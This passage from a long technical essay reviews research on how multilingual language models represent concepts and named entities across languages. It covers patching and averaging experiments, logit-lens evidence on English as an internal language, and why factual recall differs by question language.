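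Harrasse and colleagues also found that their models split Arabic words into small fragments and used the first few layers to reassemble them. A name in Arabic might therefore reach a shared representation at a later layer than the same name in English. Someone who compared the two at a single early layer could wrongly conclude that the model represents them separately.

### Changing the concept without the language

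Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched hidden states between translation prompts in Llama-2 7B. Each prompt gave five examples of words translated from one language to another, followed by a sixth word for the model to translate. In one pair, the model had to translate "book" from German to Italian in the source prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the target prompt.

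In the first experiment, they copied the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt, where the model is about to write its answer, into the same place in the target prompt. They copied one layer at a time and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts. The result depended on the layer:

| Layer copied | Typical answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon, from the target prompt | Chinese, from the target prompt |
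| 12–16 | limone | Lemon, from the target prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |
| 17–31 | libro | Book, from the source prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |

The middle row shows a change of language without a change of concept. By layer 12, the last token already encodes the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the word to be translated. Attention brings that word in a few layers later, and it is still the French word for "lemon".

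To change the concept but keep the output language, Dumas and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the last token of the French word for "lemon" with those at the German word for "book", from a chosen layer upwards. If they started at any layer up to 15, the model wrote the Chinese word for "book". Starting later had no such effect, because the concept had already moved to the end of the prompt.

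This still doesn't prove that the German and French words lead to one representation. The model could have a German-specific representation of "book" and a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese. The copied state would then trigger that procedure and produce the same answer.

Averaging separates the two explanations. Suppose the hidden state for concept C in language ℓ is a sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

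h(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ.

The average over n languages is then

(1/n) Σ h(C, ℓ) = z_C + (1/n) Σ z_ℓ.

Averaging mixes the language parts together but leaves the concept part intact. The test could easily have failed. If each language had its own unrelated representation of "book", the average would blend five different representations, and no procedure for translating from a particular language should work well on it.

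Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for a word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability in this way, so the gain came from combining languages and not just from smoothing out noise. The result held in five other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was built to be multilingual.

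The main experiment is weakened by the use of Chinese as both one of the five languages in the average and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word itself. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, in which the model wrote English definitions from states averaged over languages other than English. The definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the English word, or better. Together, the two results make it hard to defend the view that each language has fully separate representations, at least for simple words. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts and none that belong to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

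### When sharing forms in training

A model might first learn each language separately and merge the concepts later. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, looked for such a stage by running the averaging test on 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used 398 nouns and had the model translate into English, Russian and Chinese. They left both languages of the target prompt out of the average, which removes most of the problem in the earlier test. Cantonese could still have helped with the Chinese answers, because the two share many written words.

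Languages shared concept features from early in training. For most language pairs, inserting the averaged state gave the right translation about as often as an ordinary prompt, or more often, throughout the checkpoints saved during training. States taken from English alone had no clear early advantage. At first they worked somewhat better than the multilingual average when the answer was in English, but no better when it was in Russian or Chinese.

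EuroLLM processed four trillion tokens, so the 26 versions are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. The model could have represented languages separately early in training and stopped doing so before the first version.

How well a word fitted into the shared space depended on the language and the word. The averaged states improved English answers most, then Chinese, then Russian. The model mostly couldn't translate to or from Swahili and Welsh, which weren't in its training data. Common words usually translated correctly from early on, while averaged states for some rare words almost never produced the right translation. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, the averaged state did worse than asking the model to translate. Accuracy on the less common languages improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts translated between many languages, not only to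 or from English.

Körner and colleagues also had native speakers classify the errors, and found that some of the apparent improvement from averaging came from selecting the intended meaning of a word rather than from translating it better. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and an ordinary prompt could produce "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging across languages favoured the "lawyer" meaning. Averaging also led the model to translate French *tour* as "tower" instead of copying it unchanged into English.

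Averaging representations across languages could help with ambiguous names. French uses *Géorgie* for both the country and the US state, but Russian calls the country Грузия and the state Джорджия. An average that includes Грузия should point away from Atlanta, the state's capital.

Many of the remaining errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", which suggests that the averaged state holds roughly the right meaning. That isn't precise enough for a named entity. A state that produces "Canada" instead of "the United States" has the right category but the wrong country, and an auditor who relied on it would be measuring the model's attitude to the wrong government.

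### What a second language does to English

If languages share representations, text in one could change how a model represents words in another. To measure this, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models with the same design and 310 million parameters each. Some were trained only on English, and others on English with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They asked, for example, whether a model also trained on Chinese would place "wedding dress" closer to "red" and further from "white" than one trained only on English.

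Separately trained models use different coordinates, so their hidden states can't be compared directly. The researchers first rotated one model's states to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English words and phrases on 50 contrasts, such as red and white or duty and freedom. For one contrast, the disagreement between two models is

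D = (1/n) Σ |a_w · u − b_w · v|,

where a_w and b_w are the two models' states for word w, and u and v are the directions from one end of the contrast to the other in each model. D is zero if both models place every word at the same point between the two ends.

Even two English-only models disagree somewhat if they start from different random numbers. The researchers therefore subtracted that amount and reported what was left. Comparing their two sets of figures gives the size of the effect:

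| What the two models had in common | English documents | D between English-only models | Median increase with a second language | Increase as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The first two rows are the fairer test, because in the last two the bilingual model saw only half as much English. By that test, a second language moved English concepts less than a tenth as much as random variation did. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models disagreed with the English-only ones by more than the baseline, but the comparisons aren't independent because the same few English-only models serve as the reference for every second language. One unusual reference could affect many results. The baseline comes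 from only three pairs of models and varies by about 0.18 in the first two rows, as much as the effect. Each bilingual model was also trained only once.

The effect was largest in the middle layers, where the other studies find the most sharing. This is equally consistent with Chinese text altering a representation that English also uses and with the two languages competing for space in a small model. Mukherjee and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. Ordinary physical words, including names for parts of the body, shifted slightly more than words about values, rituals and food, so the effect isn't especially cultural.

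These models were trained on about 100 million tokens at most, a tiny fraction of EuroLLM's training data, and the researchers didn't test whether the shifts changed the models' output. The experiment gives a reason to check whether Chinese text about the United States affects a model's English answers about the country, but it doesn't show that this happens.

### From common words to countries

There is less evidence on named entities. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge, another example is a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that Yona and colleagues found responds to "Paris" in several scripts. The closest thing to an experiment on countries comes from monolingual models.

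Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used small models trained separately on text in different languages, with almost no English in the others' data. They ran translated sentences through an English model and a German one, collected the hidden states in two tables X and Y, and looked for the rotation W that makes

‖XW − Y‖

as small as possible. A rotation changes the coordinates but keeps all distances and angles, so it can succeed only if the two models arrange their states in a similar way. They did. Across 36 pairs of languages, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 averaged 0.78 for matching sentences in the last layer and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

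They then took a hidden state from the English model as it processed a statement about a country's capital, rotated it, and copied it into the German model as it completed a statement about another country. In most cases the German model switched to the first country's capital. The effect also appeared in four other languages. One of their measures is lenient, because it counts any increase in the new capital's probability as a success, even if the model would still name the old one. Still, the German model could use information about a country from a model it shared nothing with.

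Two separate models can't share a single representation of France, but their representations are similar enough to convert from one to the other. The same could be true within a single model, which might keep the English and German versions of a country in different places with the same arrangement. High similarity after a rotation would then be evidence that the representations are linked, but not that they are shared. The patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues are stronger evidence of sharing because they copied states from one language to another without any rotation.

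"The United States" and 美国 probably behave like "lemon" and 柠檬. Both names are very common, and Körner and colleagues found that common words fit the shared space best. Translated news and encyclopedia articles also use the two names in matching sentences. This behavior is less likely for the names of a small company or a minor politician. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models sometimes fail to map an entity's names in different languages to each other, and that when this happens, they rarely answer consistently.

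The tests would also need changes to work for names. Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer, which is enough to identify "libro" but not a name that starts with "United". The logit lens has the same limitation. A result for 美国 might not apply to the formal name 美利坚合众国, whose last token may also end the names of other republics.

A bigger difference is in what people write. Chinese and American texts say much the same things about lemons, but not about the United States. The simple sum of a concept and a language may therefore leave something out:

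h(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ + r(C, ℓ),

where r is whatever the model associates with this entity in this language only. For "lemon" it may be close to nothing. For a country it could include admiration or hostility that is common in texts in one language and rare in the rest. Averaging over languages dilutes r, so a model could pass the averaging test perfectly and still favour the United States in English and disparage it in Chinese. To an auditor, r may be the most important part.

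A version of the test for countries could measure both the shared identity and the associations specific to one language. Researchers could take the hidden state at 美国 ("United States") in a Chinese sentence and use it to replace the state at "Canada" in a French sentence about the country's capital. If the answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Washington", the state would carry the country's identity across languages. They could then insert the same state into a French sentence about whether the country keeps its promises, and compare the result with that of inserting the average state for the country's Russian, Korean and Spanish names. A difference that appeared for the United States but not for other countries would suggest that the Chinese name brings its own associations. No published study seems to have tried this.

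## Whether the middle layers work in English

The patching experiments with "lemon" and 柠檬 suggest that a model uses much the same representation of a simple concept in every language. They don't show whether that representation is neutral between languages. Most models learn from far more English than any other language, so a model could handle 美国 ("United States") by turning it into "America" early on and then working with the English word.

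The debate over whether the middle layers work in English began when Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues' *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) tested Meta's Llama-2 models in three sizes. English makes up 89.7% of the models' training data and Chinese only 0.13%, though that is still about 2.6 billion tokens.

### English words in the middle of Llama-2

In the main test, each prompt gave four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word, such as the French *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate. The researchers applied the logit lens to the prompt's last token at every layer and compared the probability of the correct answer, 花, with that of "flower", which did not appear in the prompt. To read both probabilities directly, they used 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens for Llama-2. Two other tasks had the model repeat a Chinese word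 or supply the word that a sentence described.

In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the translation prompts went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the next-token prediction | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits (a uniform guess would be 15) | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The smaller models and the sentence task showed the same pattern. On the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English, while for most other languages English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains this. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and English seemed less prominent when the output language had its own tokens.

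They didn't conclude that Llama-2 translates everything into English, partly because of a second measurement, which they call token energy:

E(h)² = [mean of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t] / [mean of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens s and t].

Here uₜ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and cos is cosine similarity. E measures how closely a hidden state h aligns with the vocabulary, relative to how closely a typical token does. It stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Much of the middle-layer hidden state therefore had little to do with predicting the next word in any language. Wendler and colleagues propose that these layers represent abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because so much of the training data was English.

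The test shows how a model arrives at a word it is about to write. It doesn't show how the model reads a name in a question, because the logit lens at 美国 would predict what comes next.

### What three readings predict for 美国

Suppose a Chinese prompt ends just before the country's name. In a model trained mostly on English, "America" might then rank high in the middle layers before 美国 does at the end. There are three main ways to interpret this:

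- The model translates into English. It works with "America" and whatever it has learned about that name, then translates the result into Chinese. A model that had never seen English couldn't do this.
- The model uses a language-neutral space. The hidden state represents the country, and "America" appears because it is the nearest word. Chinese and English prompts should then produce largely interchangeable states, and a model could have such a space without any English.
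- The model relies on whichever language dominated its training. A mainly Chinese model should show 美国 in its middle layers even when it is about to write "America" in an English sentence.

The last interpretation is compatible with either of the others. A model trained mainly on Chinese might translate its input into Chinese, or it might have a language-neutral space that lies closest to Chinese words.

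### Nouns, verbs and steering

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. No English equivalent appeared before the grammatical words *du* and *le*. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, so one would probably appear for a country's name too.

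The share of words with an English stage varied by model. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four models.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether English representations affect what a model writes. They used sentences in each of five languages to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to push it towards a topic. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the space were neutral between languages, every language's vectors should work about equally well.

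But English vectors could work best even if the middle layers are language-neutral. A model that has learned English better than Dutch may form a more accurate vector for the same concept, such as "animal", from an English sentence than from a Dutch one. The English advantage may also depend on the task. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative writing in Spanish and Chinese. The English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

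### Models that learned mostly Chinese or Japanese

The name "semantic hub" comes from a theory in neuroscience that one brain region combines information from different senses. Wu and colleagues propose that a language model likewise represents all its inputs in one shared space, and that researchers can use the logit lens to partly read this space in the model's dominant language. They tested this on models with different dominant languages.

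When Llama-3 8B processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. When Baichuan-2, whose training data is mainly Chinese, processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese.

The logit lens showed no clear language in the middle layers of BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mixture of languages. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM's middle-layer states were more alike for an English sentence and its Chinese translation than for unrelated sentences. A model can therefore represent translations similarly without the logit lens showing any intermediate language.

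Wu and colleagues found English words even when the input was computer code. At a comma in a Python list of values, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and" before the model predicted the next item. An English speaker would continue a list with "and", but the word isn't a translation of that item. An English word in the logit lens may therefore roughly describe what the model is about to do.

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three 13-billion-parameter models on 166 words in translation, repetition and definition tasks. The table shows which language was prominent in the middle layers:

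| Model | Training data | Writing Japanese | Writing Chinese | Writing French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training on 90% Japanese text | English and Japanese | English and Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese | More Japanese than English | More English than Japanese |

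The results for LLM-jp suggest that a model's middle layers can work in two languages and use the one more closely related to the output language. Before the model writes 美国, the Chinese name for the United States, its middle layers might represent the country as 米国, a Japanese name.

Shared characters could explain some of this, though. The researchers chose Japanese and Chinese words that are written differently, but one of their examples for "principle" pairs 原則 with 原则, which start with the same character. Anything that makes the first character of the Chinese word more likely also raises the score of the Japanese word, but not the score of the English word.

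The logit lens results fit better with the idea that models rely on the dominant language of their training data than with the idea that they always translate into English. English is prominent in Llama-2 because its developers trained it mostly on English.

### Does the logit lens overstate English?

The logit lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary. If a hidden state represents a country without representing any language, the method still ranks "America", 美国 and every other token. This ranking favors English because common English words are usually single tokens, while words in many other languages break into pieces that mean little by themselves. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, add that logit lens readings often contain large errors outside the last few layers.

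*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) tested how much the choice of method matters. It generated short continuations from middle-layer hidden states and identified their language. The ordinary logit lens gave considerably more weight to English than two other methods, which favoured the languages involved in the task. The first, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final output. The second estimated the language from the hidden states themselves, without turning them into words.

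The tuned lens may have the opposite bias. If the final answer is 花, the lens's training rewards turning a middle-layer "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* acknowledges the problem. The two lenses therefore can't show how much English the middle layers contain, but evidence that doesn't depend on decoding words can help.

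### Shared features without English

Harrasse and colleagues provide such evidence, because their scores depend on which texts activate a feature, not on decoded words. Their most informative model learned from equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English. It could not have been translating into English, and no other language was dominant, yet its features were still most widely shared around layers 5 and 6.

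As the share of English in the training data increased, the overlap between the other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%. But the other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%. If they were linked only through English, I would expect them to overlap more with English than with each other.

Harrasse and colleagues also traced how the models chose particular words. The models mostly used language-specific features to choose determiners, such as "the", which fits Schut and colleagues' finding that grammatical words rarely go through English. To choose content words, the models used multilingual features in the middle layers. In some of these cases, even the model trained on 90% English had no group of English features in its late layers.

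The output language depended on a small set of late-layer features, some of them active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made words in the second language much more likely, though getting the right word usually took further changes. English had fewer of these features than the other languages, which suggests that English is the default output language. This could explain why English appears in the logit lens even if the model isn't translating. If English words score highest until the late features favour another language, the logit lens will decode a middle-layer state that represents only a concept as an English word.

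These models have about 178 million parameters, so the results can't show how much a large model relies on English. Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may still be biased towards it. They didn't test country names, but their results for the model without English make it more plausible that 美国 and "the United States" could share features in a model where neither language dominates.

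### Where a model keeps track of the language

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, show that every layer of Llama 3.2 1B retains information about the input language, so any neutral space in its middle layers must exist alongside that information. They trained a classifier at each of the model's 16 layers to identify the language of a sentence from about 200 candidates. The average F1 was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

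Martins and Dunn also took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the hidden states for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. They conclude that language remains the major factor organizing the model's representations of sentences.

The test does not support so strong a claim. If each hidden state is the sum of a content part and a language part, as in the previous section, the three translations of a sentence have the same content part, which affects the distances to all three averages in much the same way. Even a small language part could then decide which average is nearest. The results rule out layers that discard the language, but not layers where translations share most of their content.

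In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) examined individual features in the same Llama model. Of about two million features, they found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle ones. Harrasse and colleagues found that early layers are fairly language-specific too. The two findings may be compatible, because Andrylie and colleagues counted only features active on more than a tenth of a language's tokens, which would exclude an early feature for a single Spanish word.

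These features matter for comparing names because they respond to context as well as to the word. Deng and colleagues found that putting a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence made Gemma 2 2B's Spanish feature more active on that noun and the feature for the noun's own language less active. "Washington" in a Spanish article could therefore have a different hidden state from "Washington" in an English one, even if both refer to the same government.

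An auditor could try to subtract the language part before comparing the two. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this could work. Using the vectors by which three models score output words, they looked for directions that distinguish pairs of languages, drawn from eight European languages. After correcting for correlations across the vocabulary, they found that directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. Related languages overlapped more, so removing the Spanish part of a hidden state might also remove some of what Spanish shares with Portuguese.

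### Whether the language comes before the content

If a model translated into English first and chose the output language later, patching experiments should reveal that order. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested for it in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took sentences that a model translated well in one pair of languages and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a prompt about a different sentence.

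In the main comparison, the successful prompts asked for English and the failing ones asked for another language. In Gemma, which has 34 layers, copying had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, it usually switched the output to English, regardless of which sentence the copied state came from. States from the right sentence began to give better translations than states from the wrong one at layer 17, scoring 36.1 against 31.8 on a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

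Multiple-choice questions about a text gave a clearer result. Copying the state from a successful run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from other questions never gave accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing.

The choice between two specific non-English languages came later, around layer 24. For closely related languages, copying the hidden state rarely changed that choice. In one comparison, only 12% of outputs switched from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. The other two models went through the stages in the same order, though the transitions were less sharp in Llama.

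Qian and Scherrer interpret this as an English default, followed by the content and then the final language. The order of the first two stages is well supported, but the default is less certain. The successful prompts asked for English, so copying their state could have transferred that instruction. Some other widely used languages written in the Latin alphabet also switched at around layers 15 to 17. And in Dumas and colleagues' patching experiment, the output language changed at earlier layers than the concept did. A model may therefore have the instruction to write Italian or Chinese before the logit lens shows an English word, in which case that word doesn't mean the output language is still undecided.

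### What an English bias could change

For an auditor, the main risk is that a question in one language brings in associations from another. Zhong and colleagues tested for this with questions whose answers depend on culture, such as a question in Japanese about when the new school term starts in Japan (April). The middle layers gave answers that reflected the culture of the model's internal language, and later layers moved towards the culture of the question's language. The dataset was small, but the results suggest that a model can go through an English-influenced stage even when its final answer is correct. If the same happens with judgements of countries, an auditor who looked only at the middle layers could find American attitudes that the model's Chinese answers don't express.

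Facts about countries seem to be less affected. Schut and colleagues took the hidden states for a question about a country's capital in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed them:

h = α · h_Dutch + (1 − α) · h_English.

As α varied from 0 to 1, the language of the answer changed, but accuracy generally stayed between its levels for the two languages. Llama 3.1 70B was more likely to answer in English. But the capital of Canada is Ottawa in both languages, so this test can't detect associations that differ between them.

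A researcher could repeat the experiment with a question on which a model's English and Chinese answers disagree, such as whether the United States keeps its promises. If the judgement and the language changed at different values of α, the model would probably represent them separately. An auditor could then look for the Chinese judgement in a prompt that the model answers in English.

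## Why a model knows a fact in one language and misses it in another

A model's answer to a factual question can depend on the language of the question. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), Wang, Adel and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" was the leading candidate in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto). *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports unstable answers across languages in four models, including the newer Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, conclude that models can't retrieve much of what they learned from English text when the question is in another language.

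Suppose someone asks in Japanese where France's capital is (フランスの首都はどこにありますか). Unless the model learned the answer from Japanese text, it has to get through three stages:

1. Connect フランス with the country it has read about as "France".
2. Retrieve the capital.
3. Write the answer in Japanese, as パリ.

A failure at any stage can produce the same wrong answer, but only a failure at the first stage means the model didn't recognize the name. An auditor looking for a feature that represents France might find nothing at フランス if the first stage failed, but the feature could be active despite the wrong answer if the third stage failed.

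### Measuring consistency

Several of the experiments use KLAR, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built from an older one. It contains 2,619 facts of 20 kinds in 17 languages. Every question ends where the answer should begin, and the researchers dropped kinds of fact with several right answers, such as which country borders another. They checked the whole answer, not just its first token. When they asked BLOOM-560M in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, it wrote 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica), which begins with the same token.

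If C₁ and C₂ are the sets of facts that a model gets right in two languages, its cross-lingual consistency is

CO = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|.

If a model gets 60 facts right in Japanese and 80 in English, including 50 in both, it gets 90 right in at least one language, and its consistency is 50/90, or 0.56. Facts it misses in both languages don't affect the score.

### Connecting the name to the entity

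In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute many failures to entity alignment, the degree to which a model maps an entity's names in two languages to each other. They tested 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters on KLAR. To measure alignment, they gave the model three examples of translated names and asked it to translate another, such as イギリス ("United Kingdom"). The score for two languages is the average accuracy in the two directions:

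Align = (A₁→₂ + A₂→₁) / 2.

They calculated alignment separately for subjects, such as France, and for answers, such as Paris. Across 136 pairs of languages, consistency generally correlated above 0.7 with subject alignment and above 0.5 with answer alignment. The correlations were weaker in the OLMo models, which learned mostly from English. Training data could explain much of the link between alignment and consistency, because a model that has read a lot of French and Spanish tends to translate names and recall facts well in both.

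Liu and colleagues therefore also looked at individual facts. They counted a fact as aligned for two languages if the model could translate either the subject or the answer in at least one direction, and as consistent if the model answered correctly in both languages. Fewer than 10% of unaligned facts were consistent. But nearly all facts were aligned for most models, and the models still missed many of them. The last two columns of the table follow from each model's average accuracy.

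| Model | Aligned | Right in both languages | Right in only one | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Over 99% | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 24% | 38% | 38% |

Gemma answered inconsistently in 36% of cases, and in these it missed the fact in both languages as often as in only one. It may never have learned the facts it missed in both.

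The definition of an aligned fact is too lenient to explain much about the remaining cases. A fact about France counts as aligned between English and French if the model can translate "Paris" into French, which only requires copying it. Gemma had about 127,000 inconsistent cases but only about 1,000 unaligned ones, so misalignment in this sense explains almost none of its failures. A stricter definition requiring all four translations might explain more.

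The low consistency of unaligned facts is also less informative than it looks. A fact counts as unaligned only if the model fails to translate the answer in both directions. If it can't write パリ when asked to translate "Paris", it probably won't write パリ as the answer to a question either, whether or not it recognizes フランス (France). The scoring also gives no credit for an alias, such as "America" where the dataset expects "United States".

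This way of measuring alignment also tests the model's output, not its hidden states. A model might translate フランス on request but not make the same connection while answering a question. The patching experiments of Körner and colleagues test more directly whether two words share a representation.

Liu and colleagues got better evidence by changing the name in the question. They either replaced フランス with "France" or added "France" in brackets after it. Adding the English name worked better than replacing the original in every model. It raised OLMo 13B's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.56 and its consistency from 0.39 to 0.55, but Gemma 12B's accuracy rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. The gains were especially large for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

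The original name was therefore an obstacle for some questions, particularly in a model trained mostly on English. But besides identifying the country, the English name may make the model recall facts as it would for an English question, which would help with the second stage. Adding an unrelated English word in brackets would help separate the two effects. Even with the English name, OLMo 13B missed 44% of the facts.

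### Changing only the name

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) largely removed the third stage from the problem. They replaced only the subject of English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" with its name in one of 52 other languages, such as the Arabic باريس. The rest of the sentence and the expected answer stayed in English, so any change in the answer must come from the name.

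For each pair of sentences, they compared the model's five most probable answers using a score called RankC:

RankC = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₅P₅.

Pⱼ is the share of the first j answers that the two lists have in common, and the weights w fall as j rises. If the list for "Paris" begins with "France, Europe" and the list for باريس begins with "Egypt, France", then P₁ is 0 and P₂ is 1/2. Two identical lists of wrong answers get a perfect score, so RankC can't measure how many facts a model loses when the name changes.

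Names from languages less similar to English changed the answers more. In Llama 3 and in XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words, the name's script mattered more than the language's family or region. The mT0 and mT5 models, which use separate networks to process input and generate output, were less sensitive to all three.

Script and language family are hard to separate in this comparison, because many languages that use the Latin alphabet are also related to English. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) separates their effects in tests of five reasoning models, including Qwen3-235B, on obscure local facts. After accounting for how well each model understood text in the question's language, the paper found that accuracy rose by 12 points on one dataset and 13 on another when that language shared a script with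 the fact's original language. Sharing a language family made no significant difference.

Starting the model's written reasoning with the main entity's name in the fact's original language added an average of 2.1 points across three models when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. So recognizing the name is part of the problem, but Qwen3-235B still scored only 28.6% when the scripts differed and 32.7% when they matched.

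#### Similar hidden states, different answers

Ai and colleagues also checked whether similar hidden states went with similar answers, using CKA, a measure of how similarly two sets of hidden states are arranged. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the hidden states for the all-English and mixed sentences grew more similar up to the middle layers. Agreement between the answers started to recover in the middle layers but fell again at the last layer. Ai and colleagues conclude that similar hidden states may be necessary for consistent answers but aren't sufficient.

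An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why a model can know a fact in one language and miss it in another. They compared Llama-2's hidden states for pairs of questions in different languages. Some pairs were translations of the same question, some asked about the capitals of different countries, and some were unrelated. From about layer 9, the hidden states for unrelated questions became less similar, but those for questions about different capitals remained almost as similar as those for translations until about layer 12. Two hidden states can therefore be alike mainly because both represent a question about a capital, even though the answer depends on the smaller part that identifies the country.

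#### Telugu names and English questions

The clearest evidence that a name can block recall comes from India. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) built IndicKLAR, a translation of KLAR into 18 Indian languages, and varied the language of the name and of the rest of the question separately. Combining this test with the model's ordinary scores gives four results for Llama 3.1 8B in Telugu:

| | Telugu name | English name |
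|---|---|---|
| Rest of the question in Telugu | 51% | 64% |
| Rest of the question in English | 51% | 84% |

In otherwise identical prompts, translating the rest of the question into English made no difference if the name stayed in Telugu. Translating only the name added 13 percentage points, and translating both added 33. In all five languages tested, an English name in an Indian-language question worked better than an Indian-language name in an English question.

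Their main result is harder to interpret. Accuracy in an Indian language could be 50 points lower than in English, but on questions that mixed English words into Indian grammar, it was within about 5 points of English on average. Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, scored between 72.5% and 73.8% on the mixed questions in all nine languages tested, and 73.7% in English. Such uniform scores suggest that the names, and perhaps the expected answers, were in English throughout. If so, mixing the languages removed the first stage and perhaps the third, which made the test close to an English one.

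Mazumder and colleagues also told models to translate the question internally and write only the answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in Hindi from 59% to 79%. But these prompts, unlike the ordinary ones, listed possible answers, so some of the gain may come from the list. In one example, the model answered "Portugal" when asked in Hindi for Ronaldo's nationality, presumably taking the name to mean Cristiano Ronaldo. The dataset's answer was "Brazil", the country of an earlier footballer called Ronaldo. The model chose "Brazil" when given the list and the instruction to translate. Its first answer was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous name, but the test would count it as a failure to recall a fact in Hindi.

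### Retrieving the fact

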